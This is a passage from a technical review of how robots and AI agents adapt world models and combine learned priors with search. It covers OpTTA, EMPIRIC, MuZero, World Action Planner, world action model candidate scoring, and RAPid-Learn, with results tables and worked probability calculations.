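Suppose the robot has pushed only the middle of the roll, and its model wrongly predicts that pushing one end does nothing. Fitting the model more closely to past pushes may not correct this, because none of them was at the end. The robot then has no reason to push the end, so it never collects the observation that would correct its model.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with a method called OpTTA (optimistic test-time adaptation). It changes the model to reduce

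prediction error on past actions + α × average predicted cost of the planner's candidates.

The predicted cost is the distance left to the goal. A planner normally reduces this distance by changing its actions, whereas OpTTA also reduces it by changing the model. It therefore favours models in which the goal is easier to reach, while the first term keeps them close to what the robot has observed. The number α sets the strength of this optimism. The idea goes back to a 1982 paper on adaptive control by Kumar and Becker.

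Mete and colleagues tested three world models on simulated tasks. They changed the images in seven ways, by adding blur and speckled noise, darkening them, altering their brightness, hue and contrast, and shifting them sideways or vertically. They also changed objects' colours and shapes, and the mass and damping of an agent in a maze. The table gives success rates after at most 30 rounds of planning when only the predictor adapts.

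| Task and change | World model | No adaptation (%) | Prediction error only (%) | OpTTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, altered images | LeWM | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Pushing a block, altered images | Temporal straightening | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Pushing a block, altered images | DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Reaching with an arm, altered images | LeWM | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Moving between two rooms, altered images | LeWM | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
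| Pushing a block, new colours | Temporal straightening | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing a block, new shapes | Temporal straightening | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, new mass or damping | Temporal straightening | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

On average, OpTTA gained 13.5 points and reducing prediction error alone gained 6.9. Both methods performed worse on the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues do not know why. When they reversed the sign of the second term to make the model pessimistic, success on a darkened version of the block task fell from 76.0% to 32.7%, below the 44.7% achieved by reducing prediction error alone.

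Mete and colleagues add optimism even though planners already favour plans that look too good. They argue that an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or produces an observation that corrects the model. This is a good argument when a failed attempt does little harm, as in these tests, where the agent can usually plan again. It is much weaker if a failed push jams the roll permanently.

### Writing the missing physics as code

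Small adjustments to a network may not be enough if the model lacks a whole mechanism. For example, a physics simulator may predict how blocks fall and collide but know nothing about glue. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, built an agent that runs experiments and writes the missing mechanism as code. The agent is a general AI model, Claude Opus 5, connected to a physics simulator and a set of ready-made robot skills. It repeats the following steps, though not always in this order:

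1. **Experiment.** The agent carries out an action and records the result. It might press two glued blocks together and lift one of them.
2. **Write the mechanism.** It replays the action in its simulator. If no setting of the existing physics explains the result, it adds code. For glue, the code counts how long the blocks have touched and joins them once a curing time has passed. Two scenes that look identical can then behave differently because of their history.
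3. **Infer the numbers.** The agent doesn't know the curing time, so it estimates a range. It gives each set of values θ a probability proportional to p₀(θ) × exp(−E(θ)/2λ). Here p₀ is the probability before the experiments and E measures how badly a replay with those values matches the recordings. If even the best values fit poorly, λ rises and the range becomes wider.
4. **Plan.** The agent simulates each plan 16 times, with different values drawn from this range, and counts how often it succeeds. If too few runs succeed, it can change the plan or do another experiment.
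5. **Revise.** It compares the real result with the prediction. If they disagree, it can change the plan, the numbers or the code.

The agent chooses the experiment whose result would best separate the possible values. If half of the drawn values predict that a domino will certainly fall and the other half that it certainly won't, pushing it yields one bit of information. The push yields none if every value gives a 50% chance of falling, because neither result would favour one value over another.

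Liang and colleagues tested the agent on five kinds of simulated task: toppling dominoes, gluing a bridge, floating a box with balloons, boiling water and steering a ball with fans. Each run had one or two training tasks, which the agent could restart, then a test task it could not restart. A run counted as a success only if the agent solved every task. All versions used the same AI model and the same skills.

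| Agent | Runs solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent with the true mechanisms supplied | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without its tool for fitting parameters | 20 |
| Direct agent, with no simulator supplied | 16 |
| Agent that writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| Direct agent with the scene files and physics engine | 14 |

The last row shows that access to a physics engine was not enough. The weaker agents often failed because they extended a pattern too far. Several had built a straight line of dominoes and assumed that a line with a turn would work the same way, but a domino hit at an angle can rotate instead of falling.

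### Uncertainty and irreversible actions

Explicit uncertainty mattered most in the balloon task. The agent had to release balloons until a box floated at the right height, but it could not reattach a balloon, and any balloon that touched the ceiling burst. EMPIRIC solved all five runs. It solved three of five without explicit uncertainty and two of five without the fitting tool. All five failures were due to burst balloons.

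In one of these failures, the agent's simulation predicted that a balloon would stop 15 mm below the ceiling. The agent released it, although earlier balloons had risen more than 15 mm above their predicted heights. If such errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 mm, the chance of hitting the ceiling is about 23%, a risk that a single best estimate doesn't show. The chance of avoiding the ceiling falls to about 60% over two such releases, and risk accumulates in the same way during a long search by a robot that can break itself.

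When the agent could correct its mistakes, careful inference was less useful. Both reduced versions solved every boiling and fan run. Without the fitting tool, the agent completed the boiling tasks in an average of 988 steps, compared with 1,331 for the full version. The agent could allow a generous margin when filling a jug, or brake the ball with an opposing fan, without knowing the exact flow or wind.

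The 16 simulations all use the same agent's code and vary only the numbers in it, so they do not cover every kind of uncertainty. If that code leaves out a mechanism that matters, all 16 can make the same wrong prediction.

### Two gusts and two dominoes

Liang and colleagues also gave the agent a real robot arm, a fan and two dominoes of unknown mass. In the training task, it had to make the lighter domino land flat in a marked patch. One at a time, the agent stood each domino about 25 cm from the fan and held the fan's button down for two seconds. The green domino did not move. The grey one fell over, slid about 12 cm and stopped in the patch.

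From these two gusts, the agent wrote a wind model in which the force is constant while the button is down and fades afterwards. It then estimated the force, how fast it fades, the friction and both masses.

For the test, the researchers moved the patch from 34 to 51 cm from the fan and asked for the heavier, green domino. The agent's simulations predicted that the fan alone could not move it there. So the agent put the green domino at 37.5 cm and the grey one at 20 cm, so that the wind would knock the grey one into the green one. The plan worked, and the green domino slid 9.9 cm; the prediction was 10.1 ± 2.3 cm.

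None of the agent's experiments had included one domino hitting another. It could still plan the collision because its simulator already contained the physics of contact and lacked only the wind. The close match was partly luck, because a domino that doesn't move could have almost any large mass, and the prediction depended on the agent's assumption that neither domino weighed more than 400 g. The result also comes from a single run on one table.

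The extra computation makes EMPIRIC slower. In the simulated tests, its median run used 424 simulated trials and took 107 minutes, compared with 64 minutes for the direct agent. EMPIRIC generally needed fewer actions in the world, which is useful if actions are risky or slow, but less useful if a ward is waiting for supplies.

Liang and colleagues supplied the geometry of each scene, as the engineers did for Spot, so the agent had to discover how objects behave but not what shape they are.

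## Letting learning guide the search

A robot can combine experience with search by trying what experience suggests, as Cully and colleagues' damaged robot did with its map of gaits, and taking some of its trials from a complete search. It then gets most of the speed of learning and keeps the search's guarantee of finding a solution if one exists. The downside depends on how often experience is wrong and how much harm a failed trial does.

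### Dividing the trials

Suppose the hospital robot has learned a prior over ways of getting past the roll of carpet, meaning a probability for each behaviour before it has tried any. A behaviour drawn from this prior works with probability q. A behaviour drawn blindly from everything the robot could do works with probability u. The robot makes a share s of its trials blind, so the chance that any one trial succeeds is

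P = (1 − s)q + su.

Call the expected number of trials E. The robot always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − P it is then back where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − P)E, which gives

E = 1/P = 1/((1 − s)q + su).

With u = 0.0001, the expected number of trials is as follows:

| Share of blind trials, s | Good prior (q = 0.2) | Useless prior (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Never succeeds |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 1,000,000 |
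| 0.1 | 5.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the robot makes one trial in ten blind, it needs about half a trial more when the prior is good. When the prior is useless, the robot wastes nine trials in ten and takes ten times as long as a purely blind search, but it eventually succeeds. In general, if s is the share of trials made blind, the mixture takes at most 1/(1 − s) times as long as the prior alone and at most 1/s times as long as blind search alone.

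The robot doesn't know in advance whether its prior is good. Suppose q is 0.2 for nine problems in ten and zero for the tenth. With s = 0.1, the robot needs about 10,005 trials on average, slightly more than blind search. Yet it solves 88% of the problems within 20 trials, compared with 0.2% for blind search. The average is misleading because the problems where q is zero take so many trials.

The robot can also do better than a fixed share of blind trials. After 20 failures in a row with the prior alone, the probability that the prior is useless has risen from 10% to about 91%. If the robot relies on the prior for its first 20 trials and then makes half its trials blind, it needs 5.1 trials on average with a good prior and 20,020 with a useless one. Both averages are lower than with a constant s of 0.1.

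These calculations assume that trials are independent and that a failed trial leaves the problem unchanged. But a trained policy often does nearly the same thing every time, so a second trial may add little to the first, and a bad shove can move the roll, changing the problem.

They also assume that failures are harmless. Suppose a behaviour from the prior ruins the robot once in 1,000 trials and a blind one once in 20. With a good prior, the robot's chance of succeeding before it is ruined is 99.5% without blind trials and 96.8% with s = 0.1. With a useless prior, blind trials raise that chance only from zero to 0.2%. A robot that can break itself should therefore do its blind searching in a model if it has one, though the model may be wrong.

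### A habit as a stored search result

Baranski and Tani end their paper by suggesting that "maybe a habit is just a cached search result", which fits this arithmetic. On this view, acting from habit and working out something new are the same process. The agent acts from habit when the first behaviour in the search succeeds, and solves problems deliberately when it has to go further down the list. The hospital robot's usual route is a habit with q close to 1. On the morning of the carpet, q drops to zero and the search continues to the next behaviour.

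They hope for a theory in which prior knowledge only re-orders an infinite set of behaviours, perhaps with a neural network setting the order. ARMS does not do this yet because its rules for ordering plans are fixed.

Re-ordering an infinite list can break the guarantee, though, because a robot that tries every possible push first will never try anything else. It can avoid this by taking every tenth trial from a complete search. The 500th plan in that search is then tried by trial 5,000, however low the prior ranks it, but it helps only if it still works from wherever the robot has ended up.

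The agent also has to notice when its habit has failed. If it is following a plan, a missed waypoint shows the failure. A policy network has no such built-in test, so another part of the system must decide when to stop relying on it.

Learning also does more than a cache, which only returns answers already found. π0.7, for example, folded a shirt with arms for which it had no folding data. A trained policy interpolates between stored answers, which makes it useful but makes its failures less predictable. Learned preferences can outlast the conditions that justified them, as the astute agents' slow recovery in a swapped maze suggests.

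### Search and habit in MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, stores search results almost literally. It has a learned model that predicts rewards, a policy network that proposes actions, and a value network that estimates how good a position is. Before each move, it simulates many sequences of actions, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action with the highest

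Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the action's average predicted result so far, π is the probability the policy network gives it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all actions at that point. The number c is about 1.25.

Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1. Every simulation so far has tried A, with an average result of 0.1, and B's result counts as zero until the program tries it. After ten simulations, A still has the higher score, 0.42 to B's 0.40. After 11, B scores 0.415 to A's 0.411, so the program tries B next. A strong preference for one action therefore delays the alternatives without excluding them. MuZero then trains its policy network to match how often the search chose each action, so next time the network immediately proposes what previously took a search to find.

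*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines where this search helps. They ran versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated bodies, and scored them from 0% (an untrained policy) to 100% (the full MuZero). A version that looked only one step ahead in training and never searched to choose its actions had a median score of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to produce training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Planning two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go.

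Search contributed less after training. Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents on new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. They concluded that planning can make up for a small distribution shift if the model is good enough, but doesn't produce strong generalisation by itself. This is an old result about one algorithm, but it was early evidence that adding search to a learned system doesn't necessarily make it good at new problems.

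A later study by He, Moerland and colleagues, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), suggests one reason. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and compared the learned models' predictions with the real outcomes. The more the behaviour a model evaluated differed from the behaviour that had produced its training data, the less accurate the model became. The policy network partly protected the search from these errors by steering simulations towards actions that the model could predict well.

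That protection is welcome when the alternative is a planner that exploits its model's errors. For a one-off problem, however, the right action may be one that the policy considers unlikely, and this is also where the model is least reliable. (In these three games, search did beat the policy alone throughout training, but He and colleagues note that the value network may deserve some of the credit.)

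### Proposing, imagining and correcting

Newer systems can draw their proposals from a general AI model, which knows about far more than one game. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, combined such a model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a world model that generates video. For each part of a task, the planner works as follows:

1. The general model looks at the camera images and proposes a simple action, such as moving the gripper to a particular point.
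2. The world model generates a video of what would happen.
3. The general model watches the video and corrects the action. If the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket, for example, it raises the target point.
4. The planner tries several nearby targets in the world model. If it has a trained policy for a skill such as grasping, it also imagines what that policy would do from each one.
5. The general model picks the best imagined outcome, and the robot carries out that action.

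The table compares this planner with three alternatives: the same general model with the same skills but no imagined videos, the best of three methods that choose among candidate actions from a trained policy, and the policy π0.5 by itself.

| Test | Trials | World Action Planner (%) | Without imagination (%) | Choosing among a policy's candidates (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 250 | 72.0 | 42.0 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
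| Objects in new places | 300 | 82.0 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| New tasks, simulated | 100 | 78.0 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| New tasks, real robot | 40 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The trained policies often completed the first of two tasks and then stopped moving, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one to the start of the other. When objects moved, the policies kept reaching for the old positions, much as they did in LIBERO-Plus. World Action Planner avoided both problems by first moving the arm to a place from which a familiar skill would work.

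The gap between the first two columns is the best evidence here that searching in a model helps, since both versions had the same general model and skills. The middle columns suggest that the source of the candidates matters too. Two of the three methods that chose among a policy's candidates used the same world model and the same kind of judge as World Action Planner, and did even worse than the figures shown. Ranking a policy's candidates helps little if they all reach towards an empty spot.

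Good proposals also reduce the number of samples a planner needs. Zhang and colleagues compared their World Action Planner with VLMPC, an earlier method that samples candidates more widely, and gave VLMPC the true simulator instead of a learned model. With 16 samples, VLMPC succeeded in 46% of the combined tasks and 50% of the new layouts. World Action Planner reached 58% and 66% with a single imagined and corrected attempt, and 72% and 82% with six samples. On the new tasks, however, VLMPC reached 76% and World Action Planner 78%, so wide sampling can perform almost as well when it has a perfect simulator.

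Their error analysis shows why the local search varies only a few numbers. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is how many numbers describe a target. Halving this part takes eight times as many candidates if d is 3, but 16,384 times as many if d is 14. Adding candidates does not reduce errors in the world model or in the judge's ranking.

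They also prove a result relevant to problems with a fat tail. Suppose many tasks share the same physics and differ only in their goals. A planner's model can then learn something useful for every task from a recorded movement, whereas an imitator learns from an expert's demonstration only about the task demonstrated. With 1,000 demonstrations and 500 tasks, the imitator gets two per task. In the worst case, its average loss therefore grows with the number of tasks, while the planner's does not. But the proof requires the planner to recognise success on a task it has never seen, and its advantage appears only when there are very many tasks.

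The tasks in these tests were new only in a limited sense. For the simulated new tasks, the researchers trained the world model on 50 exploratory runs in the same environment. For the real robot, which had to put a green or a purple can in a basket, they used ten failed attempts with the green can. It is impressive that failures were enough, but a robot with a one-off problem would have to make those ten attempts itself, with nobody to reset the scene between them.

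### Was there a good candidate, and did the robot pick it?

A *world action model* generates a robot's actions together with a video of their expected results. It can generate several options, so a robot could choose the actions whose video looks most promising. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this can achieve in simulated kitchens, using the world action model Cosmos Policy.

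They stopped the simulation at 48 decision points, generated 16 candidates at each, and ran every one to the end of the task. Afterwards, they knew which candidates had worked:

- At 32 points, all 16 candidates succeeded, so any choice was right.
- At ten points, all 16 failed, so no choice could help.
- At six points, some succeeded and some failed.

A random choice would succeed 68.9% of the time, and a perfect one 79.2%. A scoring method could improve on chance only in the last six cases, where just 17.7% of the candidates worked. Choosing by the model's own estimate of success led to failure in all six, as did using a separate AI model to judge progress from the images. Choosing by a simple measure of similarity to the current image succeeded once, about as often as chance would.

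Because the first test had only six decision points, Yuan and colleagues ran a second with 64, spread over whole tasks. Choosing at random among the 16 candidates at each point succeeded 50.2% of the time, choosing by the model's own estimate 51.6%, and choosing perfectly 59.4%. Better scoring could therefore add up to about nine percentage points over random choice. But none of the candidates worked at 26 of the 64 points, so better candidates could add more than better scoring.

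These 26 points resemble the useless prior in the mixture calculation, although 16 failures don't prove that q is zero. If each candidate had a 5% chance, all 16 would still fail 44% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment, where they ran the model 16 times from the start in each of 720 kitchen scenes. It solved 64.3% of the scenes in the first run and 77.4% at least once in 16 runs. If it had a 64.3% chance in every scene, 16 runs would almost always include a success, so q must be high in some scenes and close to zero in others. Selecting candidates with more varied movements didn't help either, which suggests that the model rarely proposes the missing behaviours.

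Scoring can work better than this. In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) ranked candidates from another world action model by how plausible the video was under the model itself and how directly the model had arrived at the actions. After each movement, their method compared the predicted video with the camera's recording, and trained a small network to predict such mismatches. On two-armed tasks in cluttered simulated scenes, success rose from 55.8% to 60.9%. Picking at random from the same candidates gave 53.5%, and extra candidates helped only when the ranking was reliable.

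However, the gain came mainly from experience with the same task. The small network, which keeps what it has learned from one attempt to the next, reached 59.3% by itself. The two measures that need no such feedback reached 55.4% and 55.1% when used separately, slightly below the original model. An agent that encounters the task only once would have to rely mostly on these two measures at first.

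### Representing the future without searching it

A world action model can also help without comparing candidates. Generating video is slow, so some researchers keep video prediction in training but leave it out when the robot acts. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared such a *latent* model with an *explicit* one, which generates the future while it chooses actions. Both had the same network, training data and training budget.

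| Test | Explicit (%) | Latent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (LIBERO) | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Unseen tasks | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| Unseen tasks, after training on videos of them | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The two models look equivalent on familiar tasks, but they differ by 14 points under changed conditions. Tests on familiar tasks alone would therefore not show the benefit of using computing time to imagine the future.

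Zhou and colleagues found that the explicit model's lead came mostly from the first step of its image generation rather than from planning. The model starts with random noise in place of the future images and turns it into clear images in ten steps. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the researchers stopped this process after the first step, when the network had processed only noise, and let the robot act on the network's internal state, without retraining the model. In each of the four harder tests, the model stopped after one step beat the latent model by between 8 and 90 points. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test, and they slightly lowered performance under changed conditions.

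The robot therefore benefits from preparing to predict the future, even if it never finishes the prediction. When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros, performance fell sharply, probably because the network had learned to process noisy images during its original training on video and had never seen zeros there.

They then trained a model, Simple-WAM, to act after this one step. It reached 79.5% under changed conditions and took 75 milliseconds per batch of actions, compared with 287 for the explicit model and 62 for the latent one.

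None of these models proposes several actions and compares their results, so the improvement comes from learned generalisation. The study didn't test a search over imagined futures, so it doesn't show that one would be useless. It does show that a system can generate a detailed future and do well without using that future as a plan. On unseen tasks, even the explicit model succeeded only 6.25% of the time when it had no videos of the tasks, and there would be no video of a one-off problem.

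### Learning to use a few imagined trials

An agent can also learn how to search. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, Miconi, McKee and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make three imagined attempts at a task before a single real one. It remembers what happened in each imagined attempt and can do something different in the next.

The agent moves around a small grid with zombies that harm it, "angels" that kill zombies, and blocks it can use once, either to kill something or to break a door. It met these elements in training, but never all three kinds together, which ensured that the test was new. In the test, zombies surround the agent, the angels are locked in one room and a harmless cow is in another. The agent has one block, which it should use to free the angels rather than to kill a zombie or let out the cow. It can work this out by simulating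 how each element behaves.

The agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first imagined attempt, but did so more often as the attempts went on. To check that the imagined attempts influenced the real one, the researchers let the agent practise in the true simulator and changed the reward it received there when an angel killed a zombie. The agent opened the right door in 86% of real attempts with the normal reward of 2, 61% with a reward of zero, and 25% with a penalty of 4. Freeing the angels is worthwhile even without a reward, because dead zombies stop hurting the agent.

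The agent did worse when it imagined the attempts with its own learned model, and its final score stayed well below the best possible. The researchers traced most of the loss to the part of the model that predicts what happens next. Three attempts were about as many as this task needs, because there are only three obvious things to do with the block, fewer than with a roll of carpet.

Training had to encourage this behaviour, because an agent may otherwise learn a good immediate response to each training task and have no reason to use its imagined attempts. The researchers therefore kept generating new tasks and added one to the training set whenever the agent did much better in its last attempt than in its first.

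### Starting to learn when a plan fails

An agent can also plan first and learn only when the plan fails. In *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), a simulated agent has to make a pogo stick in a grid world based on the game Minecraft. It plans with a list of known actions, each with conditions and expected effects. If an action doesn't have its expected effect, the agent uses reinforcement learning to find a replacement for that step. The replacement succeeds if it reaches any state from which the agent can plan the remaining steps, so the agent never has to relearn the whole task.

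In one test, the agent suddenly needs an axe to cut down trees. In another, the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to fetch water. The results table compares the main version of RAPid-Learn with a learning agent that had mastered the original task and was then retrained on the changed one.

| Change | RAPid-Learn (steps to adapt) | Retrained agent (steps to adapt) |
|---|---|---|
| Axe needed, agent must fetch it | 2,350 | 98,000 |
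| Table on fire, agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 167,000 |
| Axe needed and table on fire, tools at hand | 4,020 | 176,000 |
| Trees give planks instead of logs | 6,820 | 68,600 |
| Rubber only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | Did not succeed |

The plan makes learning 10 to 44 times faster where both methods succeed, because the agent can tell from it which step of the plan to work on. But the agent practises that step over many episodes, each of which begins with a reset. If it uses up something it needs, the episode ends with a penalty and another begins. At one time step a second, 2,350 time steps take about 39 minutes and 28,500 take nearly eight hours. This method would suit a renovation that leaves carpet in the corridors for months better than a single roll that is there for one morning.

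The main version also has a prior, though an engineer wrote it. While exploring, the agent favours new actions and the action that has just failed, on the assumption that whatever is new caused the problem. With the new kind of tree, the prior reduced the average from 37,300 steps to 28,500, but the number of steps varied widely between runs, so this difference could be chance. When trees gave planks instead of logs, the agent adapted faster without the prior, in 1,720 steps instead of 6,820, and then succeeded more often, in 96% of episodes instead of 86%.
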